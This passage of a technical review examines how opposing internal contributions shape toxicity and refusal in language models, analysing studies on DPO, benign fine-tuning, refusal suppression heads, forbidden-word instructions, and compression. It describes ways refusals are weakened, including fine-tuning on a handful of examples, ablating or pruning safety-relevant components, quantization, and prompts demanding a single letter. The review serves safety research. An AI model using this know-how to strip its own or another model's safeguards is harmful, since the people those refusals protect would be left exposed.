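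The neurons that became less toxic fall into four groups, based on whether their output vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether their activity before DPO was positive or negative. A neuron whose output vector points away from toxicity promotes toxicity when its activity is negative, because negative activity reverses the vector's direction.

| Output vector | Activity | Role before DPO | Change with DPO | Share in GPT-2 Medium | Share in Llama |
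|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward toxicity | Positive | Promoter | Weaker | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Promoter | Weaker | 50.9% | 25.5% |
| Toward toxicity | Negative | Suppressor | Stronger | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Suppressor | Stronger | 3.2% | 24.6% |

Lee and colleagues had considered only the first group. GPT-2's shares are uneven because 87% of its neurons have negative average activity, compared with about half in the other three models.

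The next step was to copy the post-DPO activity of whole groups into the original models. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores, where lower is better:

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons | Weakened promoters | All four groups | Neurons that became more toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.216 | 0.139 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.465 | 0.278 | 0.536 |
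| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.337 | 0.260 | 0.686 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.307 | 0.138 | 0.611 |

(The paper's appendix gives 0.221 instead of 0.191 for Mistral after DPO.)

In GPT-2 Medium, the weakened promoters alone reproduced nearly all of DPO's effect. In Llama they reproduced only 12%, and most of the reduction appeared when the researchers added the strengthened suppressors. These results may depend on the order in which the groups were added, since the researchers didn't test the suppressors first.

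The four groups cover every combination of the two signs, so by definition they contain every neuron that became less toxic. Even if DPO had shifted all neurons at random, about half would have become less toxic, and copying only that half would probably lower the score too. A control with random shifts of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from this selection, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

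In Llama and Gemma, copying only the helpful half of DPO's changes worked slightly worse than DPO itself, even though DPO also includes the harmful half. Some of DPO's effect may come from attention heads, which the experiment did not change, or from changes specific to each prompt, which averaging removes.

### How large are the opposing changes?

Calculating a gross-to-net ratio for DPO's changes requires the total decrease and total increase in toxicity writing. Yang and colleagues plot these totals for each layer but don't give the numbers. The percentages of neurons whose toxicity writing decreased and increased allow a rough estimate if the average decrease was as large as the average increase. For every 100 neurons in GPT-2 Medium, the decreases would then total 58.5 units and the increases 41.5, making the gross change 100, the net change 17 and the ratio about 6. The same assumption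 gives ratios of 17 for Llama, 25 for Mistral and 29 for Gemma.

These estimates depend heavily on the assumption. If the average decrease were twice the average increase, Gemma's ratio would be 2.7. The patching results suggest that the two sides were unequal in some models. In Llama, the helpful changes lowered the toxicity score by 0.218 and the harmful ones raised it by only 0.040, while in Gemma the effects were 0.228 and 0.198. But a toxicity score isn't a sum of contributions, and patches can damage a model. In GPT-2 Medium, copying the harmful changes doubled the logarithm of perplexity, so the high score of 0.853 comes from a model that was much worse at predicting text than before.

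The choice between gross and net also affects how important the toxic neurons seem. The 2024 version reports that toxic neurons with positive activity account for only 4.9% of the total reduction in GPT-2 Medium. That total appears to be the gross decrease, since the four groups make up 100% of it. If the increases cancelled 71% of the decreases, as they would if the average increase equalled the average decrease, the same neurons would account for 17% of the net reduction. Patching these neurons produced 18% of DPO's effect on the toxicity score. The match between 17% and 18% may be luck, but 4.9% probably understates how much these neurons matter.

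These ratios all describe the changes that DPO made. They don't measure how closely promoters and suppressors of toxicity balance in the finished model, which depends on the size of every contribution after training. A model could have large opposing contributions that DPO barely changed, or small ones that it changed a lot.

### Could small disruptions bring toxicity back?

DPO makes small changes throughout the model, and *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* infers from this that "small disruptions anywhere in the model" could reactivate harmful behavior. The paper doesn't test this inference, which holds only for some kinds of disruption.

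Small changes to many contributions add up if they all favor one side, but mostly cancel if their directions are random. If GPT-2 Medium's 98,304 feedforward neurons all made contributions of the same size, changing each by 1% toward toxicity would shift the total by about 983 times the size of one contribution. Changing each by 1% in a random direction would typically shift it by only about 3 times that size.

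An experiment by the same team tested such a one-sided change, but in the direction that lowers toxicity. They edited 55% of the feedforward neurons in the original models, without DPO, by 1% each. Every edit either weakened a promoter of toxicity or strengthened a suppressor. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, at least as low as with DPO in every case. Perplexity hardly changed, but another measure of text quality dropped slightly. The edits apply at every layer and every token, so their effects can build up in ways that a single sum doesn't capture, but the result still shows how much a uniform 1% change can do when all the signs agree. Running the same edits with random signs would test the claim about disruptions anywhere.

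Lee and colleagues' change to seven neurons was also directed and concentrated, so neither result is much evidence about accidental damage. Severe damage could still restore toxicity by changing what the remaining neurons compute, as when pruning made GPT-2 small's name movers favor the wrong name, but that would not be a small disruption.

### What stays and what shrinks after harmless fine-tuning

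Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model on harmless data, and this can weaken its refusals. The model might have lost the ability to recognize harmful requests, or it might still recognize them but refuse less often. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) distinguished these explanations in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, using 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of the fine-tuned versions, the compliance rate on harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

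The researchers trained probes on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They did this at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, a fixed series of markers between the request and the answer. The model computes the first word of its answer at this last template token.

At the end of the request, every fine-tuned model kept at least 97% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the median separation kept was 38% for models with weakened refusal and 87% for those that still refused. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation remained at this point (a rank correlation of −0.87). Harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side, while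 harmless ones stayed where they were. On a scale where harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones originally averaged 1, the harmful requests that a model now answered were at 0.39 and those it still refused were at 0.62.

Some loss at the second position is normal. A probe for the length of the request, an unrelated property, also lost separation there, keeping 58% in models with weakened refusal and 72% in the others. Part of the drop in the harmfulness reading reflects a change in how the model stores the information, because new probes trained on the fine-tuned models recovered 67% of the original separation. The probes worked less well on requests from unfamiliar sources, where the reading at the end of the request fell to a median of 84% in the models with weakened refusal. The contrast between the positions held in all of these checks, which shows that the information is still there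 but not that the model uses it.

Other work also finds that fine-tuning makes shallow changes and leaves existing abilities in place. Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit instead of building a new one. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) found neurons that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts even in base models, which have had no safety training. Altering these neurons in a base model changed what it wrote but not how often it refused, while altering the corresponding neurons in a safety-trained model did change refusals. Training seems to connect an existing signal to a new behavior, and later training can weaken that connection without removing the signal.

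### Refusing and complying as separate scores

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, come closer to following the two sides of a refusal. They trained a model to refuse every harmful request in their test, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples. The Llama-3.1-8B version then gave unsafe answers to 60% of those requests. They applied the model's final step to the residual stream after each layer to get logits, and compared the highest logit among a set of refusing tokens with the highest among a set of complying tokens.

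In the original model, the refusing logit grew through the late layers and overtook the complying one. After fine-tuning, the refusing logit still grew, but the complying logit rose earlier and ended up higher. Guo and colleagues conclude that compliance overrides a refusal signal that still exists. The difference between the two logits is better evidence for this than either logit alone, because a single logit has no fixed zero point.

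Their evidence about where the change occurs is weaker. They conclude that the final layer is the main cause because copying the internal state after that layer from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. But that state contains the output of every layer, and only the final normalization and the unembedding come after it, so copying it would restore almost the whole margin wherever the change occurred.

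They also measured how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to small changes in the weights. In one part of the last feedforward layer, sensitivity in the most sensitive direction rose 11.2-fold. This is consistent with refusals becoming easier to disrupt, but it could also happen simply because refusals became less likely. The measure uses gradients of the log-probability of a refusal, which shrink toward zero as the probability approaches 1, so a model that almost always refuses has low sensitivity. A drop in the probability of refusal wouldn't explain why sensitivity kept falling in the middle layers.

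After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples was enough to bring the rate of unsafe answers back to zero, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the fine-tuned model's answer with an apology reduced unsafe answers from 60% to 2% without further training, although in a version with less safety training it only reduced them from 86% to 35%. Since a fixed apology contains no information about the request, these results support the view that the ability to refuse survives fine-tuning.

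### Which way harmless training pushes

Much of the evidence suggests that training on harmless data favors compliance over refusal, rather than acting like random change. Cao and colleagues ran 63 short fine-tunes on three sets of general instructions and answers, and harmful compliance rose in all of them. Most of the models started near zero, so even random change could hardly have lowered their compliance. But Ministral-8B started at 24%, so its compliance could have moved in either direction, and all nine of its fine-tuned versions ended between 46% and 92%.

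The effect of fine-tuning on compliance depends heavily on the content of the data. Fine-tuning on school mathematics or medical questions usually left compliance within a few points of the original, though mathematics raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that harmful answers rose by an average of about 5 points across eight models fine-tuned on mathematics problems with worked solutions. The average barely changed when the models were trained only to copy text from the same questions. Neurons important for safety changed more during the mathematics training than a comparison group of neurons did. This shows where the changes were concentrated, but not whether they weakened promoters of refusal or strengthened suppressors of it.

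*DataShield* (2026) proposes that harmless fine-tuning weakens safety mainly because examples of an assistant answering every request teach the model to comply in general. This would explain the consistent direction. It would also explain why Guo and colleagues found that choosing the harmless examples least similar in their effect to harmful ones didn't prevent the damage. Llama's rate of unsafe answers still reached 53% to 71% after training on 100 such examples.

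Repeating the same fine-tune with a different random seed also changed compliance in Cao and colleagues' experiments, by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Harmless training is therefore best described as a directed change whose strength depends on the data, plus random variation. Training on harmful examples has a more direct effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on ten harmful examples quickly degraded the internal structure behind refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, and argues that general forgetting doesn't explain this well.

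DPO's small, scattered changes may also not predict what later fine-tuning does. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO spreads its changes because its loss discourages departures from the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks this constraint, so its changes could be larger and more concentrated. Consistent with this, restricting the size of the updates reduced unsafe answers in Guo and colleagues' experiments. With LoRA, a method that limits fine-tuning to a small set of added weights, 11% of answers were unsafe after 100 examples, compared with 60% when all the weights could change. After 5,000 examples, the figures were 31% and 68%.

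### Weaker promotion or stronger suppression?

None of these studies measures the balance of promoters and suppressors of refusal before and after later training. Cao and colleagues' probe gives only a net reading at each position. Suppose the reading before the answer is the sum of promoters totaling +10 and suppressors totaling −9, and fine-tuning reduces it from 1 to 0.38. The promoters may have shrunk by 6.2%, the suppressors may have grown by 6.9%, or both may have changed much more, with the changes mostly offsetting each other. Guo and colleagues track two scores, but each is still the net of many contributions. A rise in the complying logit could come from new promoters of compliance or from the loss of components that used to suppress it.

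In runs that ended with weakened refusal, the separation before the answer had fallen to 50% after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final 45%, but compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This would make sense if most requests began with a large margin of refusal. Early training would remove much of that margin without changing many answers, and small further losses would then switch more requests to compliance. The timing does not indicate how the opposing contributions that make up the margin changed.

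The effect of further safety training depends on whether fine-tuning weakened the promoters or strengthened the suppressors. If the promoters weakened, the training could strengthen them again. If the suppressors grew, it might restore the margin by adding promotion, leaving a larger gross and a higher ratio than before. The quick recovery with ten safety examples is consistent with either explanation. The formula Yang and colleagues applied to toxicity could help decide between them, with the refusal direction as W and a chat model before and after harmless fine-tuning as the two models. Adding up the positive and negative contributions separately at each stage of training would show whether the two sides shrink, grow or diverge in size.

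## Refusals and forbidden words as contests between opposing contributions

Several studies have measured parts of the balance between components that promote refusal and components that suppress it in fully trained models. Most suggest that refusal results from strong promotion with limited opposition, at least when researchers measure whole layers. But some reasoning models contain attention heads that work against refusal, and in one multilingual model the estimated contributions for and against refusal are nearly equal. Telling a model not to say a certain word also produces opposing contributions, though the instruction seems to work partly by weakening those that promote the word.

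### Heads that work against refusal

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, asked why some of these models comply with harmful requests. They trained a probe that estimates from a model's internal state h how likely it is to refuse:

refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and w and b are learned during training. The training data were 256 internal states from the model's last layer, taken at the final token before the answer. The refusals came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the ordinary answers from UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations. The probe classified over 95% of held-out examples correctly.

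Yin and colleagues then applied the probe to every token of the reasoning. In models that often gave harmful answers, the score climbed, levelled off about as high as in safer models, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which are fixed markers that close the reasoning. They call this fall the refusal cliff. Safer models showed little or no cliff, and cutting a model's reasoning short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common.

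Since the closing markers are always the same, any information about the request has to reach them through attention. Yin and colleagues therefore multiplied each head's output at the cliff by w, which is direct logit attribution with the probe's direction in place of a token's. Most heads contributed little, but a few, mainly in deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Yin and colleagues call these refusal suppression heads.

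Ablating 3% of the heads, by setting their output to zero, reduced harmful answers to below 10%. For comparison, two unmodified models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 31% and 32% of requests in one test set, and to 38% and 19% in another that uses deceptive prompts. Ablating 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score, but the researchers did not generate text at that level because ablating so many heads can make the output collapse. Milder damage from ablating fewer heads could also reduce harmful answers without producing refusals, but the rise in the refusal score suggests that damage does not fully explain the reduction.

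Yin and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair limits what ablation can show and that they examined only attention heads. They plot each head's contribution but don't total the two sides, so the result shows that heads oppose each other but gives no gross-to-net ratio.

### What the refusal probe measures

The probe's two training classes are harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered, so they differ in both harmfulness and refusal. A probe can separate them by detecting harm, without detecting any intention to refuse. A high score during the reasoning may therefore mean only that the model has recognized a harmful request. A better test would use harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

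Weng and colleagues measured harmfulness and refusal separately in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 reasoning models. Their probes could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning. They also measured how much more the feedforward layers favored refusing words on harmful requests than on harmless ones. This difference was small a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but jumped to a median of 16.76 at the start of the answer. In these models, most of the refusal appears when the answer begins, rather than building up during the reasoning and then collapsing.

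This doesn't refute the refusal cliff, since Yin and colleagues found little or no cliff in Qwen3's reasoning models. The measure also depends on words that open a refusal, which a model is unlikely to promote mid-reasoning, whether or not it is about to refuse. The ablation's effect on the answers doesn't depend on how one interprets the probe.

Further training also suggests that the ability to refuse is still there. Yin and colleagues chose the 700 training examples with the largest cliffs from a safety dataset of 40,000. Training on these reduced harmful answers from 32% to 5% in one distilled model and from 31% to 3% in the other, close to the 2.5% and 1% reached with the full dataset. The other selection methods used at least 5,600 examples, so it is unclear how much the choice of examples mattered. Guo and colleagues restored refusals in their fine-tuned model with only ten examples.

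### Nearly equal estimates in a multilingual model

Kompella and Mahajan (2026) report the closest match between the two opposing contributions in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*. They studied Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and Indian languages. It sends each token through a few of its many feedforward networks, called experts. Such models often refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in a less widely used language.

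On requests that Sarvam refused, the researchers estimated each layer's effect on the logit of a refusing token by multiplying the layer's output by the gradient. The experts in the last layer contributed +9.5 and the attention in that layer −8.9, while other layers were near zero. The net is 0.6 and the gross is 18.4, so the ratio of gross to net is about 31. In a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest positive and negative estimates were +10.2 and −10.2, which cancel to within rounding, so the ratio has no meaningful value.

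Unlike direct contributions, these estimates don't add up to the logit. The last attention layer feeds the last experts, so its −8.9 includes any effect it has on them, and the two figures may partly overlap. Direct logit attribution gave much smaller values, +2.5 for the last experts and −2.0 for the last attention layer. It also gave −3.0 for the experts one layer earlier, whose gradient estimate was near zero. Only the final normalization and the unembedding come after the last experts, so the gap between 2.5 and 9.5 probably reflects how the two methods treat normalization.

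Changing the model gives better evidence of opposition. When Kompella and Mahajan halved the output of the last attention layer, Sarvam refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and perplexity rose by only 9%. Sarvam also refused one of 35 harmless requests. Reducing the output to a quarter restored refusals for only 37% of the harmful requests and nearly doubled perplexity, so the layer evidently has other functions that the model needs.

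Editing a few of the heads with the largest estimates had no effect, so the opposition may be spread over more heads than the few edited. This was a weaker test because most responses ended before the model refused or complied. Strengthening the promoters worked less well than weakening the opposition. Doubling the output of the last experts stopped half of the harmful answers in a test of six, but it also degraded the text and more than doubled perplexity.

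### When a prompt demands a single letter

Sometimes a competing answer is enough to displace a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compared open questions about hazardous topics with multiple-choice versions. On 154 questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice, demanding only a letter as the answer cut the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal, from about 0.5 to 0.05. Saying only that the question was multiple choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. The demand for a letter therefore accounts for most of the change, and it had a similar effect in Qwen3-8B.

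The researchers then looked for the heads that add most to the logits of A, B, C and D. Ablating the top ten in Llama lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised that of "I" from under 0.01 to 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers changed almost nothing. In Qwen3-8B, the probability of the correct letter was much harder to lower and that of "I" stayed near zero, so the causal result holds only for Llama.

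The paper concludes that selecting a letter suppresses refusal. But the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, so "I" becomes more likely whenever the letters become less likely. Suppose the four letters together have a probability of 98%, the correct letter has 77% and "I" has 0.75%. Now lower the logits of all four letters by 2 and leave every other logit alone:

- The probabilities must be divided by 0.98e⁻² + 0.02 = 0.153.
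- "I" rises to 0.0075/0.153 = 4.9%.
- The correct letter falls to 0.77e⁻²/0.153 = 68%.

These values are close to the measured ones, even though nothing in the example acts on the logit of "I". The ten heads lower the margin of "I" over the correct letter, but they may do so only by raising the letter's logit. Comparing the two logits separately before and after ablation would show whether the heads also lower the logit of "I".

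Demanding a letter as the answer also appears to leave less refusal to suppress. At layer 11, the internal state's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that Llama usually refused. For the multiple-choice versions it was under 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. The ablated heads are in roughly layers 24 to 31, so they can't have caused a difference at layer 11. The weaker refusal signal may also be why ablating those heads brought "I" back only to 0.05. In Qwen3-8B, the difference in similarity was weak and noisy.

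### A ratio from the log-odds of refusal

Another way to look for opposition is to remove the refusal signal and see how far the model then leans the other way. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* did this on 64 harmful prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, measuring the log-odds of a refusal at the end of the prompt:

log-odds = log(p/(1 − p))

where p is the probability of a refusing token. The average was 4.94 in the intact model, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. It was −4.06, or 1.7%, without the signal at one layer, and −12.64, or about three in a million, after a broader removal.

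For a rough gross-to-net ratio, we can treat the fall in log-odds as the signal's contribution and whatever remains as the contribution of everything else:

| Removal | Signal | Everything else | Gross | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | +9.01 | −4.06 | 13.07 | 2.6 |
| All layers | +17.59 | −12.64 | 30.23 | 6.1 |

The net is 4.94 in both rows because the refusals are the same, but one intervention implies more than twice as much cancellation as the other. Later layers can restore some of a signal that is removed at only one layer. Removing it at every layer prevents this, but may also disturb other information that shares the same direction.

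Neither row is an exact decomposition, because later components respond when the signal is missing. Each row also has only two parts, each the net of many contributions, so a finer division would probably give a higher ratio.

The negative remainder doesn't have to come from suppressors either. If a refusing word were one of 60 equally likely first words, its log-odds would be −4.08, so the model may reach −4.06 because it has many other ways to begin a response. This explanation is less plausible for −12.64, though an intervention this broad could produce a value that low by disrupting the model.

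The same study provides evidence for a promoted signal. Disabling the strongest connections that build the signal lowered the log-odds to −9.73, while disabling random connections left them at 4.55 or higher. Restoring only the signal, with those connections still disabled, raised the log-odds to 4.10, recovering 94% of the loss. Nearly all of the connections' effect on refusal therefore passes through this one signal. This result applies to one measurement at the end of the prompt, and the study does not trace how a harmful request normally produces the signal.

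### Evidence for a mostly promoted signal

Weng and colleagues measured cancellation most directly, in 18 pairs of models. Each pair consists of a base model and the chat model that developers made from it through post-training. For each layer, the researchers calculated how much more it favored refusing words on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. They then divided the total of the negative values by the total of the positive ones. If the result is C, the gross-to-net ratio is (1 + C)/|1 − C|:

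| Layers | Stage | Negative total divided by positive | Gross-to-net ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Base | 0.78 | 8.1 |
| Feedforward | Chat | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Attention | Base | 1.66 | 4.0 |
| Attention | Chat | 1.20 | 11 |

Post-training therefore made the feedforward layers much more one-sided in favor of refusal. The ratio for attention rose because its positive and negative totals moved closer together, even though the negative total shrank relative to the positive one. In chat models, attention's overall effect on refusing words is slightly negative. In the six reasoning models with reasoning switched off, the median total at the start of the answer was 13.94 for feedforward layers and −1.47 for attention.

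Attention seems to matter more for the information it supplies to later feedforward layers, which turn it into a refusal, than for its direct effect on the refusal score. When Weng and colleagues altered early attention outputs, the score shifted, but restoring the later feedforward layers to their original outputs removed much of the shift.

The ratio of 1.9 is not comparable to the 15 or so that Oskin's typical figure implies for ordinary predictions. Oskin counted individual neurons and attention channels, whereas in Weng and colleagues' totals, opposing neurons within a layer cancel before they are counted. Weng and colleagues also subtracted the values for harmless prompts, which removes any contribution that is the same on every prompt. Such const
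contributions made up much of the cancellation in Oskin's baseline model.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) examines how four chat models build the refusal direction. The direction is a difference between two averages, so it is exactly the sum of the differences in each component's average output. The paper measures each component's share with the projection ratio that Janiak and colleagues used to track erasure, here comparing the component's difference to the whole direction. The shares of all components before the point where the direction is measured add up to 1.

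Siu and colleagues found that most of the components they examined contributed positive shares, the largest from attention, while two feedforward layers in Qwen3-4B contributed negative shares. However, they calculated shares only for components they had already selected as important for refusal, which together made up 50% to 63% of the direction. The selection could have left out suppressors, and the remaining components may include promoters and suppressors that cancel each other.

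Attention has the largest positive shares here but a slightly negative total in Weng and colleagues' results. Both findings can be right because one study measured an internal signal partway through the network and the other measured refusing words at the output. Yan and colleagues also found attention heads that support refusal, mostly in the lower layers of a reasoning model with its reasoning switched off. Ablating those heads reduced refusal more than ablating random ones.

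### One refusal signal or several

Multiple refusal signals in a model cancel each other only when some oppose others. Joad and colleagues compared the directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and close to zero for several pairs. The directions are clearly different, but most of them point partly the same way.

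Strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for more information. Yet without the safety signal, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that called for non-compliance for reasons other than safety. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a core set of internal features, with additional features for particular kinds of refusal.

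In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had one request that the model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one that it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. In six models, the highest cosine similarity between the two refusal directions at any layer was 0.70 to 0.79.

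The overlap was uneven. A classifier trained on safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a length of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common direction. This follows from the similarity, since √((1 + 0.79)/2) is 0.95, so it is not separate evidence for a common signal.

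Having several signals also makes refusal harder to measure. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separated the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B into parts. Removing one of these parts reduced formal refusals to harmful requests from 100% to 75%. Another 15% of responses deflected the request, for example by calling it dangerous, and 10% did neither. A margin based on phrases like "I cannot" would count a deflection as a move toward compliance even if the model still withheld the harmful content, so some apparent suppression of refusal may be a change of wording.

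### Forbidden words

An instruction not to say a word creates a more explicit conflict, because the model may already be about to say it. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2 chat models to complete a factual statement truthfully without using a certain word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the forbidden word might be the right answer, "California", or an irrelevant word, "Florida". The odds of the right answer were over 1,000 times lower when it was forbidden than when a wrong answer was, a drop of about 7 in log-odds.

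The researchers divided the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 parts (1,024 attention heads, 32 feedforward layers and the embedding) to find which were responsible. They ran the model with the wrong answer forbidden, then swapped in each part's output from a run with the right answer forbidden. They kept the other parts fixed, so this measures only direct contributions. Swapping in the 35 strongest suppressors together suppressed the right answer as much as swapping in all 1,057 parts. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, it took 36 and 34 parts.

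The remaining 1,022 parts must therefore roughly cancel, and some of them make the forbidden answer more likely. As with Oskin's 53 components, a small set of components can reproduce the net effect while leaving out large contributions in both directions.

Of the 35 parts, 28 are attention heads. The top ten heads put an average of 20% of their attention on the forbidden word, compared with under 1% for other heads, and many of them lower the logit of whatever word they attend to. They attend to the forbidden word more when it is also the right answer, which suggests that the suppression is partly coupled, as with head 10.7 in GPT-2 small.

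Wang and colleagues also showed that this mechanism can suppress the wrong word. One of the heads tends to attend to "California" even when the prompt doesn't forbid it. With "floor" as the forbidden word, the model completed the bridge sentence with "California" 96.3% of the time. When the prompt described the model as "an obedient assistant from California", the rate fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Restoring the strongest suppressing head to its earlier output raised the rate to 37.3%, so that head caused part of the error.

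### Why instructions not to say a word fail

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied the opposite failure, in which a model says the forbidden word anyway. Rana later corrected several errors and reran every experiment, and the figures here are from the corrected version.

The study uses 2,500 prompts that call for a one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is". For each prompt, Rana measured how likely Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was to give the expected word, then added an instruction not to use it and sampled 16 answers. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers when its original probability was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was 80% or higher. Individual prompts varied widely around this trend.

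Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer still contained the forbidden word, and 624 prompts failed. Among prompts with an original probability of at least 80%, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. Some of this gap follows from the definition, because a failure requires the word to remain likely.

Direct logit attribution located much of the difference in the last layer, number 27. For the same high-probability prompts, the contributions to the forbidden word's logit with the instruction present were:

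| Outcome | Feedforward layer | Attention layer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model avoids the word | +9.66 | −1.18 | 8.48 |
| Model says the word | +12.43 | −0.78 | 11.65 |

The attention layer opposes the word only weakly. The feedforward layer accounts for 2.77 of the 3.17-logit difference between the sums. Without the instruction, the contributions were nearly the same in both groups. In this layer, then, a successful instruction works mainly by reducing the promotion of the word and less by suppressing it directly. The figures are for a single logit, so they do not show how much the instruction helped alternative answers.

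Rana tested the role of each layer with activation patching on 250 prompts, half of them failures. In runs with the instruction, Rana replaced the internal state at the answer position with the state from a run without it, one layer at a time. Replacements through layer 17 changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. In successes, replacing the state after any one of layers 18 to 25 raised the probability by at most 0.07. The increase was 0.24 after layer 26 and 0.38 after layer 27.

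The last figure, 0.38, is the instruction's total effect on these prompts. It doesn't show where the suppression happens, because replacing the state after the final layer replaces everything that determines the output. The small changes up to layer 25 show that the last two layers could still lower the word's probability when starting from a state unaffected by the instruction. They could get the instruction only by attending to earlier tokens. Yet replacing a single attention layer's output changed the probability by no more than 0.10, perhaps because either of the last two attention layers can pass on the instruction when the other can't.

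In failures, the replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so the instruction had made the word more likely. This average depends on the choice of prompts. The patching sample was balanced across levels of original probability, whereas 70% of all failures had an original probability of at least 80%. In that group, the instruction usually reduced the word's probability, but not enough to prevent the failure.

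Across all 624 failures, the instruction raised the word's probability in 27%, lowered it by more than 0.1 in 40%, and made little difference in the remaining third. It also raised the probability in 13% of successes, so naming a word can make it more likely without causing the model to say it. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so attention did not predict the outcome.

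Rana suggests forbidding a category, such as cities, instead of naming the word, but did not test this. It might help where naming the word makes it more likely, but probably not where the instruction suppresses the word too weakly. In those cases, a developer can block the word during generation. Blocking a token sets its probability to zero, however strongly the model promotes it. *Don't Say It!* (2026) compares this method with others in models playing the word game Taboo.

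## Whether safety behaviors are easier to unbalance than other behaviors

The claim that cancellation makes safety behaviors unusually fragile has two parts. The first is that the same disturbance makes a model lose its refusals before it loses comparable abilities. An ability is comparable if the undamaged model exercises it about as reliably as it refuses, for example by choosing one answer over another with a similar margin. The second is that refusals fail because the contributions for and against them nearly cancel.

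Safety behaviors can be easier to unbalance than other behaviors without relying more on cancellation, and vice versa. For example, if noise shifts all margins by about the same amount, refusals with small margins fail before abilities with large ones, even when the abilities involve far more cancellation.

### Refusals and abilities after compression

Wei and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing a small share of a chat model's neurons can stop most of its refusals while leaving most of its general abilities intact. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, ran the same kind of test on four similar or newer models. Three of them then complied with at least 85% of harmful requests while losing less than 8% of their accuracy on general tasks.

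The method is designed to pick neurons that matter for harmful requests and spare those that matter for harmless ones, so this result doesn't show that refusals fail before other behaviors when all are disturbed equally. A matching test would be to find neurons that matter for arithmetic but not for refusal, and count how many must be disturbed before arithmetic fails.

Ordinary quantization isn't targeted in this way, so it allows a fairer comparison. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of six models and various number formats. In nine of them, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved. The largest drop, 68 points, was in Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, a common 4-bit method, while the main quality score rose by 8 points.

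Seven of the nine cases were among the 11 builds made with GPTQ or AWQ, another 4-bit method. Most builds in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, kept refusing. At 4 bits or more, the refusal rate of every GGUF build stayed within 3 points of the original, according to a language model that judged the replies.

Kadadekar's count can't show how often refusals fail first, because Kadadekar looked for cases in which refusal falls and quality holds. The count has no separate category for builds that write worse but refuse as before. The quality scores may also miss lost abilities, because they measure how closely a text resembles a reference.

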